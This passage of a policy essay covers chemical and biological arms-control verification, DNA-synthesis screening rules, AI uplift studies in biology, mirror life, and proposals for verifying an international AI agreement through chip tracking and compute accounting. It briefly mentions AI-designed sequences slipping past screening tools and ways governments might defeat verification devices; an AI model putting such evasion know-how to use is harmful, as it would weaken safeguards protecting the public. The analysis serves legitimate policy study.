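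Challenge inspections are for undeclared sites. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. The OPCW has to give only 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country. The Executive Council can block the inspection only if three quarters of its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it. The inspected state can protect secrets by covering equipment or locking away papers, and can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country.

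Notice and delay together can therefore take up to five days. This may not matter much at a chemical plant, because traces of nerve agent can remain in pipes and soil for a long time. The Georgetown article notes that people can clean a biological laboratory quickly, so the same procedure would work less well in the biological treaty.

No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have discouraged some cheating, but governments may also be reluctant to reveal their intelligence, offend the accused state, or be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The threat is also weaker than it was in 1997 because nobody has used the power in nearly thirty years.

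### Seventy-two thousand tonnes, and some that nobody declared

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, at a depot in Kentucky. This completed the destruction of all the stocks that eight countries had declared to the OPCW, 72,304 tonnes in total. Russia and the United States had owned well over nine tenths of that. The treaty's original deadline was 2007 and it allowed extensions only until 2012, so the United States finished eleven years after the last permitted date.

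Inspectors could confirm that declared chemical weapons were gone, but not that governments had declared everything. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed or destroyed. In April 2017 a Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than eighty people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed an extension of their work.

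The OPCW can decide by vote, so its members could act despite vetoes in the UN Security Council. In 2018 they empowered its staff to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. That was a very small penalty for a government fighting to survive. The OPCW gained much freer access to suspected sites only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

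Poisonings of individuals are even harder to prevent by counting stocks. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared arsenal of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. A local woman later died after her partner found the discarded container and gave it to her. Britain held the Russian state responsible, which Russia denies. The chemical treaty also has a general purpose criterion, which already banned Novichok, but members did not add it to the treaty's declaration lists until 2019.

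Governments were still looking for an effective penalty eight years after the Salisbury poisoning. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and over the chemical believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

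The threat of being identified may not deter an attacker. Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, suggests in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) that Russia may have used such a recognizable poison because it wanted people to guess who was responsible. He estimates that a reliable way of identifying attackers would reduce states' biological weapons activity by only 10 to 25 per cent. He speculates that the hope of attacking in secret accounts for about half of states' motive, and that identification could remove at most half of that.

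### Did the inspectors make the difference?

Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspections have been vital to the OPCW and that the lack of them has undermined the biological weapons treaty. But much of the difference in how the chemical and biological treaties have fared might have existed without inspectors.

The main owners of chemical weapons had begun to give them up before the treaty. In 1985 Congress ordered the US Army to destroy its older chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and cut their stocks steeply. But the 1990 agreement never took effect, and Russia kept destroying its weapons under inspection even after its relations with the West broke down in 2014. The inspectors probably helped sustain the decision to disarm, though they did not cause it.

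Governments may also have given up chemical weapons because they were not very useful. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive a gas attack, although both sides then fight more slowly. By the 1990s, precise conventional weapons could do most of the same jobs. Gas remained useful against people without protection, and Syria used it against them.

The same explanation would cover most of the biological record. The introduction to the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection cites a count of 23 countries that had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme at some time since 1915. Most had abandoned theirs by the time they joined the treaty. CBW Events gives the treaty, even without inspectors, much of the credit for keeping the weapons from becoming widespread, but governments that saw little use for them might have dropped them anyway. The Soviet Union shows the danger of relying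 on governments to give up the weapons without inspections. Nathan Paxton, the collection's editor, notes that experts still disagree about whether biological weapons favour the attacker and have little evidence of what governments believed.

Timing is another possible explanation, but it does not explain why later talks on a biological protocol failed. Soviet negotiators accepted challenge inspections in principle only in 1987, under Gorbachev. A chemical treaty signed in 1972 would almost certainly have had no inspectors either, and Soviet chemists would have been free to cheat on it. But the biological protocol talks ran from 1995 to 2001, when relations were still fairly good and negotiators could study a chemical inspectorate at work.

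Jane Vaynman, whose work with Andrew Coe explained why inspection can endanger the inspected, developed a further explanation with Tristan Volpe. It depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and industries use it. If the uses are hard to distinguish, one side needs more inspection (a higher *a*). An inspector who looks at a widely used technology will learn many unrelated secrets, so the other side can accept less inspection (a lower *b*). Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by these two factors.

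| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships, tanks and aircraft: limits that states check from outside or with restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: a "dead zone" where agreements usually fail |

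On this view, the biological treaty is the one agreement governments reached in the dead zone, and they reached it only by leaving out verification. The theory explains why the same countries could agree on inspectors for chemical weapons but, a few years later, could not agree on them for biological weapons. It also fits the American objection about trade secrets.

The weak point in Vaynman and Volpe's argument is how they classify the two weapons. The chemical industry is at least as widespread as biotechnology, and chemical companies worried about their secrets too. Vaynman and Volpe put chemical weapons in the easier category because armies used the technology for only a few tasks, but they also describe biological agents as weapons for specialized units with narrow missions. The difference between the two may owe as much to the quantities needed. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent,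 so inspectors can set thresholds and look for missing material. Bacteria multiply, so a country could replace a destroyed stock from a single vial.

Iraq's case suggests that inspectors can succeed even in biology. After the 1991 Gulf War the UN sent inspectors with very wide powers, and Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme. The inspectors discovered that it had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, nearly two centuries' supply for its hospitals, which used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq admitted to a weapons programme in July 1995, but admitted filling bombs and missiles with germs only after a senior official defected that August. The inspectors had needed four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and could not easily refuse them.

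In most of these cases the crucial information came from an insider or an exile. Wasil and colleagues mention that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, even though nuclear inspectors already had access to the country. But the inspectors could then check the claim, and they found violations. After the Sverdlovsk accident, governments had suspicions but no inspectors to send. Following up tips is perhaps the most valuable thing an inspectorate does, and it can only do this if it already exists when a tip arrives.

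### What treaties leave to the police

On 20 March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. The police's main suspect in that attack was a local man whose wife was among the victims. Later in 1994 investigators found traces of sarin near the cult's compound. The police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the cult expected one and attacked first.

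The chemical treaty was not yet in force, but even if it had been, inspectors would probably have had little chance of finding the factory, which was in a religious compound near Mount Fuji. They would have visited the chemical plants that Japan declared, and Japan did not know about this one. A challenge inspection would have required another government to suspect the compound.

Both treaties instead oblige governments to prevent such activity on their own territory. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until it passed one within weeks of the attack. It had already made producing biological weapons a crime in 1982, the year it joined the biological treaty. The cult nevertheless spent years trying to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax, and sprayed its products around Tokyo. The material was ineffective, so nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. Without monitoring,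 the law was as ineffective inside Japan as the treaty had been between states.

Bostrom calls this work preventive policing, and most of the useful clues come from ordinary commerce. Aum bought equipment and chemicals through front companies, from sellers who had no duty to ask what a religious group wanted with them. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that the best way to stop such groups is to limit what they can obtain. For biological weapons, that increasingly means checking who orders custom DNA.

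## Screening DNA orders before biological weapons become easy to make

Biologists who need a gene can send its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes the DNA from chemicals and posts it to them. In 2002 researchers at the State University of New York used commercially made DNA to build infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, without starting from any live virus. One of the researchers, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing", according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

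The case for checking DNA orders now is that fairly few companies make DNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) cites a map of just over 700 known suppliers worldwide, far fewer than the laboratories that buy from them. But desktop machines that print DNA are moving production into those laboratories. If a working check exists before these machines become cheap and capable, manufacturers can build it into them. Otherwise, governments may have to watch tens of thousands of laboratories instead of several hundred companies.

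### What a supplier checks

At a careful supplier, software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. The supplier also checks that the customer belongs to a real institution and has a plausible use for the material. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order, and the supplier fills it, asks for more information or refuses. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, admits that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale. He adds that a competitor who skips the check may win the order.

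Reviews are a burden because many alarms are false. Harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. Suppose, for illustration, that one order in a hundred raises an alarm and each review costs $100. Reviews then add an average of $1 per order, which is 0.2 per cent of the price of a $500 gene but 5 per cent of a $20 order. Epstein and colleagues note that falling DNA prices have left suppliers with less margin to pay for human reviewers.

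Refusing an order also achieves little if the buyer can go elsewhere. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would recognize a dangerous order. If someone then approached three suppliers at random, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one would recognize the order. This would be a valuable warning if the supplier told the police. Iklé's question of what happens after detection applies to lone buyers as well as to governments.

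Sentinel Bio also wants outsiders to remain unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. A public ranking would help honest customers choose a careful supplier, but it would also help dishonest customers find a lax one. This secrecy makes it hard for the public to tell whether screening works, so somebody independent has to test it.

### Two decades of voluntary rules

Suppliers began screening DNA orders even though no law required them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. Other suppliers followed, partly to protect their reputations and partly to shape any future regulation.

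Congress began in December 2004 by making unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison, although the virus was still very difficult to synthesize. This was a rare case of a government banning a weapon before it became easy to make, but the law did not require suppliers to look for violations. It also defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, so suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might be a serious felony.

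In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* invented a company and had a small, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA sent to a house in London. That December an American government advisory board recommended common screening standards and proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed them. It also urged Congress to repeal the smallpox law. Officials chose to write voluntary guidance instead, because they could revise it easily and would not need a regulator.

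In 2009 the gene synthesis industry argued about how much screening it could afford. A mainly German group of companies prepared a code that relied on human experts to judge doubtful matches. Two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a fixed list. Critics said it would miss more, and the two suppliers soon withdrew it. In November they and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which drew up a common procedure for checking orders and customers.

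The US health department published its voluntary guidance in 2010 and finished a broader version in 2023. According to ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a summary from the department's emergency-preparedness office, the department now asks suppliers and customers to keep records when they transfer worrying sequences, and makers of desktop machines to check sequences before the machines produce them.

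President Biden's administration made compliance with the 2024 rules a condition of federal funding, as the advisory board had proposed in 2006. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules. They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It will not take full effect until October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation, even though much of the industry supported the measure.

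### What the law requires in late 2026

Of the four sets of rules in the table, only the current American policy is both adopted and binding, and it applies only to people who receive federal money for life-science research. The Senate bill and the EU proposal would reach further because they would bind suppliers directly, whoever their customers are.

| Place | Who must comply | Who checks | Penalty |
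|---|---|---|---|
| United States, current policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, who must buy from certified suppliers; phased in by October 2027 | The standards agency NIST tests suppliers and their software | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility, with possible action for defrauding the government |
| United States, Senate bill | Suppliers and makers of equipment, whoever their customers are | Auditors, under rules from the Commerce Department | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations |
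| European Union, proposal | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Member states | Up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, since the 2024 guidance is voluntary | Nobody | None |

In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes two important improvements on the 2024 rules. NIST will test whether suppliers can recognize dangerous orders, so the government no longer has to rely on their own claims. The operators of approved screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Universities have a strong reason to supervise their staff, because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

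The policy does not cover private buyers. *A risk-based framework* gives an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A future president can also rewrite the policy, and NIST has to carry it out only if the agency has the money. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the funds will arrive, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The same article reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes suppliers will end up screening all their customers. That would be simpler than running separate systems for federal and private orders, but nothing requires it.

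Legislation could close that gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate the trade. The fines in the table come from PolicyRisk's summary, which has the same title as the bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with a House bill early in the session that begins in January 2027.

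The European Commission proposed EU-wide screening rules in December 2025, arguing that national rules differed or did not exist. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that the proposal covers desktop machines as well as DNA. According to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, the text still had to be translated in mid-2026 before the European Parliament and the member governments formally scrutinized it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

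### How much warning is there?

An attacker also needs the laboratory skill to turn DNA into a virus, so the remaining warning time depends partly on how long that skill stays scarce.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025 they randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and set them laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. One group had help from AI models, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent).

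The trial had too few successes to distinguish a useless assistant from a rather helpful one. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. Six points would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both some harm and a large benefit.

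The models in the trial are now more than a year old. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Wrong advice was therefore an obstacle, along with lack of practical skill. This makes the result less reassuring, because developers can reduce wrong answers with each new model, even though hands-on skill still takes people time to learn.

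Other assessments are more worrying, though most measure knowledge rather than laboratory work. Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Hong's participants had to carry out their plans, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

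In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress to require screening. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they described in their letter "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from people who want them. Their companies know the models well but also have an interest in a safeguard that DNA suppliers would mostly pay for.

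The American policy will be fully in force in about a year. Hong's trial gives no sign that large numbers of novices will be able to build a virus before then, but it can't rule out that current models would enable them to. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have much of the skill and for whom getting the DNA may be a larger part of the difficulty.

### Gaps between countries and cheaper machines

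A country's inspectors cannot easily check DNA suppliers abroad, but a dangerous virus made there could still spread across borders. Zakaria and colleagues report that only a small fraction of the world's known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without saying so. Many poorer countries lack rules, usually because their governments have not considered the subject, so free screening software and technical help might achieve a good deal.

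China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It has no national screening policy, although large Chinese companies such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say that they screen. ChinaTalk wants the US and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI. Agreement should be easier to reach than it was on atomic energy in 1946, because neither government would have to open its military sites. But without access to those sites, screening would do little to stop a government that makes its own DNA.

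Mehta and Hopkins think the United States could spread screening without a treaty because its market is so large. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. If Congress required every supplier that sells to them to screen, and those suppliers screened all their orders, American law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That would be a large improvement for one country to make, but a determined buyer would look for a supplier that the law didn't cover.

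Compulsory rules could also harm honest research. Small laboratories have fewer people to answer questions about an order, and small suppliers find compliance harder to afford than large ones. Mehta and Hopkins warn that established firms could benefit from rules that keep new competitors out. Large suppliers' support for regulation therefore calls for some caution, though this incentive doesn't suggest they are wrong about the danger. Public standards and independent screening services could make it cheaper to enter the market.

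Falling equipment prices are a harder problem because they gradually make screening by suppliers less effective. The American policy requires new desktop machines to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. For machines already in use, it only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that this leaves a risk. Each year of delay adds more machines that the rule does not cover. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing such machines.

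AI may also weaken the screening software. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that some AI-designed sequences could get past existing screening tools, and that the tools caught most of them after an update. Monrad and colleagues expect the tools to need more repairs and accept that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped. Inspectors of nuclear material have a more stable task because the properties of plutonium are fixed.

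### Delay, detect and defend

If screening can only slow attackers down, its value depends on what people do with the extra time. Esvelt, who helped found a free screening service called SecureDNA, set out a broader plan in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a new pandemic on their own. If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, a group of that size would probably include none, but if novices gained the same ability and the group grew to thirty million, it would include about thirty.

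Esvelt proposed delaying attacks through universal DNA screening and a treaty against experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic. He modelled the treaty on the nuclear test ban. Once a laboratory publishes evidence that a virus would spread among people, anyone able to assemble it knows what to make. Virologists who favour such research reply that it can guide vaccine development and help health agencies decide which animal viruses to watch. A ban would remove those benefits, and a secret weapons programme might ignore it.

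To detect outbreaks, Esvelt wanted laboratories to sequence the genetic material in sewage and other samples and look for anything that was increasing exponentially. This does not require a list of known threats, so it could reveal a virus that nobody had predicted. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks sooner is about 25 times smaller.

His defences included highly protective masks for essential workers, to keep food supplies, power and hospitals running, and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in the air. These would also help against natural diseases. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation because screening is only one of many tools. Masks and lamps avoid much of the difficulty of Drexler's active shields, which had to recognize and destroy weapons that nobody had yet designed. But governments would have to buy them in quantity before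 an outbreak, and stockpiles are easy to cut in years without one.

### Mirror life

Scientists have proposed giving up one dangerous capability, the creation of mirror life, before anyone has it. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones.

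In December 2024 Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell, and 37 other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. Organisms that prey on bacteria might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists recommended that nobody try to make them and that funders refuse to support such work, unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

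The *Science* paper estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least ten years away, so the warning time may be unusually long. Little should be lost by giving them up, because the paper did not propose stopping work on individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting medicines. Sceptics question whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food in a world made of the opposite molecules. The paper answers that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. Nobody could safely test this by releasing one.

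The responses so far have been advisory. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. At a conference in Manchester that September, scientists disagreed about whether research should stop earlier, for example before anyone builds a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome could help produce medicines, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

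Neither UNESCO's committee nor the conference could enforce a moratorium. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids making mirror bacteria as weapons, but a laboratory that made them for a peaceful purpose would not violate it. For now, funders probably have more influence than government inspectors would, because making mirror bacteria requires rare expertise and years of expensive work. Funders would have no influence over a government that paid for the research secretly, and they would lose influence if the methods became cheap. Suppliers of mirror-image DNA and proteins could start checking their customers much as ordinary DNA suppliers do, which would cost very little now because they have so few customers.

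## Building verification for advanced AI before an agreement exists

DNA screening is easiest while few companies make DNA. Researchers who want to monitor advanced AI make a similar argument about computer chips, because only a few companies can produce the most powerful ones. No international agreement limits AI development, but these researchers are working out how inspectors could verify compliance with one, so that governments that suddenly wanted an agreement, perhaps after a disaster, would not have to do years of engineering first.

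### Why they start with chips

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on data until the model performs well. The most capable models have needed thousands of specialized chips running for months. These chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count, starting with a factory's output. Training methods and finished models are harder to track, because a better method can fit in an email and anyone who has a finished model can copy it.

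The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty based on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need five years to reach the limit, while a thousand would need a month. Inspectors who know where the large groups of chips are can therefore leave small owners alone.

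The American consultants of 1946 chose to control uranium for similar reasons. But dangerous uranium plants had few other purposes, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a bank's customer service chatbot, so knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is being used for.

### What inspectors could check

Finding the chips is the easiest task. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors could start at once if governments let them into data centres to count chips and install cameras. Later, chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That may be enough to show which region a chip is in without giving military planners an address,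 as Baruch's survey of Soviet plants would have done.

Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by keeping accounts, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. The operator of a data centre would list its jobs, inspectors would repeat some of them, and the two sides would add up the chip-hours. The centre would pass if the unexplained remainder was too small for a forbidden training run. Ten thousand H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of those operations to rule out a training run of 10²⁴. They would also have to repeat the jobs in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order.

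They see more promise in limiting how fast data can enter and leave a small group of chips. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to read anyone's code.

Governments may also want to test each other's models. They would need to know that the model being tested is the one in use. Each side will also want to keep its model and its test questions secret. Some chips can already run approved code in a sealed environment, though perhaps not securely enough to withstand an attack by a determined government. The tests are a weaker point, because researchers are still learning how to measure what a model can do.

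*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, drawing on the literature and 18 interviews with experts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so with several in place, the others would still work if one failed.

| Layer | What it would show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
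| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing, from records that the chip keeps | Some features are common, but the security problems are severe and owners may have to replace old chips |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether the data fits the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Whether the declared work adds up to the computing done | Engineers could add them to existing sites, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
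| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Nearly ready, though results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Simple and familiar, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and other violations | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

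The methods that could start soonest depend on people. Two of the six layers, whistleblowing and interviews, are not fully independent, because a government that frightens its engineers weakens both. The devices would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect that governments could defeat them until engineers have made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one type, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, would take less than two years to design and test. That estimate covers only the engineering, and governments would still have to agree on who makes the device and who may inspect it.

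Even perfect verification would only show that a developer had followed a technical rule, and a model can stay under a computing limit and be dangerous anyway. Baker and colleagues warn that somebody still has to find rules that make AI safer.

### What delay does to monitoring

Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring gets harder the longer governments wait, partly because chips spread and more companies learn to make them. The growing number of chips matters less if new ones have monitoring built in. As a hypothetical example, if the world's stock doubled every year and manufacturers added the features in 2028, older chips would make up only an eighth of the stock by 2031. If manufacturers waited until 2030, four times as many chips would lack the features, and inspectors would have to find those chips and monitor them by other means.

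The number of suppliers may matter more. Scher and Thiergart note that American export controls make monitoring easier because fewer governments end up with large numbers of chips. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which foreigners would find harder to track. President Trump acknowledged the problem in November 2026, saying, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought China was probably many years behind, which would leave time to use the present bottleneck.

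An agreement could stop developers from training larger models, but it could not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are above the proposed limit, and both models are free to download.

Better methods also weaken any fixed limit. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 14 months. If *h* is the halving time, then after *t* months a training run of fixed size is worth

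*E* = 2^(*t*/*h*)

times as much as it was at the start. The last column below shows how long it would take before a run of 10²² operations, the size at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, could match a run of 10²⁴ today.

| Halving time | Gain after three years | Gain after five years | Time for 10²² to match today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6 times | 20 times | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 23 times | 180 times | 4.4 years |
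| 5 months | 150 times | 4,100 times | 2.8 years |

At the middle rate, regulators would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 5.5 × 10²¹ within five years to hold capability at its current level. That is below the draft's current monitoring threshold, so inspectors would have to monitor many more people.

The table may exaggerate the problem for small training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much past algorithmic progress came from methods that help more as computing power grows, and that small models had therefore improved far more slowly than people had assumed. A limit that kept runs small would then stay effective for longer. Progress might also slow if nobody could test new methods on a large scale.

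To counter the erosion, Scher and colleagues propose that the coalition could change the limits after the agreement took effect and would restrict research into better training methods. The research restrictions would be much harder to enforce. Researchers can work on ideas without a warehouse of chips, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews and whistleblowers. They would also have to decide which ordinary computer science was forbidden. This is a harder version of Drexler's problem that biochemistry leads to nanotechnology by small, useful steps.

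Developers may also change what they use chips for. They can improve a model after its main training or have it compute for longer before it answers, and a limit on training would then address only part of the danger. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring may one day have to cover these activities.

### A century of research in a few years

AI could also shorten the warning time for other weapons. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with roughly 4 per cent for human researchers. They expect the results to include new weapons of mass destruction, and they doubt that people can always leave such problems to later AI systems.

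A tenfold speed-up in research could leave too little time to build an inspection system. If a weapon would normally arrive in thirty years and an inspection system takes fifteen, eight for technical work and seven for politics, governments can safely wait for years before starting. If research goes ten times faster, the weapon arrives in three years and the technical work takes less than one, but the politics still takes seven. Even if governments start immediately, the system is almost five years late. AI might help diplomats draft a treaty, but it seems unlikely to make rival governments trust each other ten times sooner.

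There are good reasons to doubt such a fast change. Research has become harder as the easy discoveries run out, so more effort has not brought a matching increase in progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that continuing to double the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Experiments also take time. If AI made nine tenths of research a hundred times faster and the rest stayed the same, a century of progress would take about eleven years. If it could speed up only half, the same progress would take about fifty. Nobody knows the real share, and it probably varies widely between fields. Software may need little physical testing, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is therefore more plausible for cyberweapons than for a weapon that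 needs new factories, but a planner could not safely ignore it for either.

### The treaty draft and the letter

Scher and colleagues would start restricting AI training without waiting for better verification technology. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices would later reduce the need for inspections. An appendix sets out stages leading up to the full agreement.

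This order shortens the period of exposure but requires intrusive inspection in the early years, when the two governments would trust each other least. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, crude tools raise *a*, the least inspection that would reassure the other side, possibly above *b*, the most that a government can safely accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they want a text ready for when it does.

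Engineers can do much of the preparation without a treaty. Baker and colleagues want companies to volunteer their data centres for pilot programmes, and experts to try to defeat the instruments before anyone relies on them. Scher and Thiergart list work that has to begin early because it takes years, including building the devices and trusted data centres and tracking existing chips. The seismologists who prepared for a test ban are an encouraging precedent, although they had 18 years before the negotiations began. Like them, AI researchers have plenty of real activity to practise on, since companies train models all the time.

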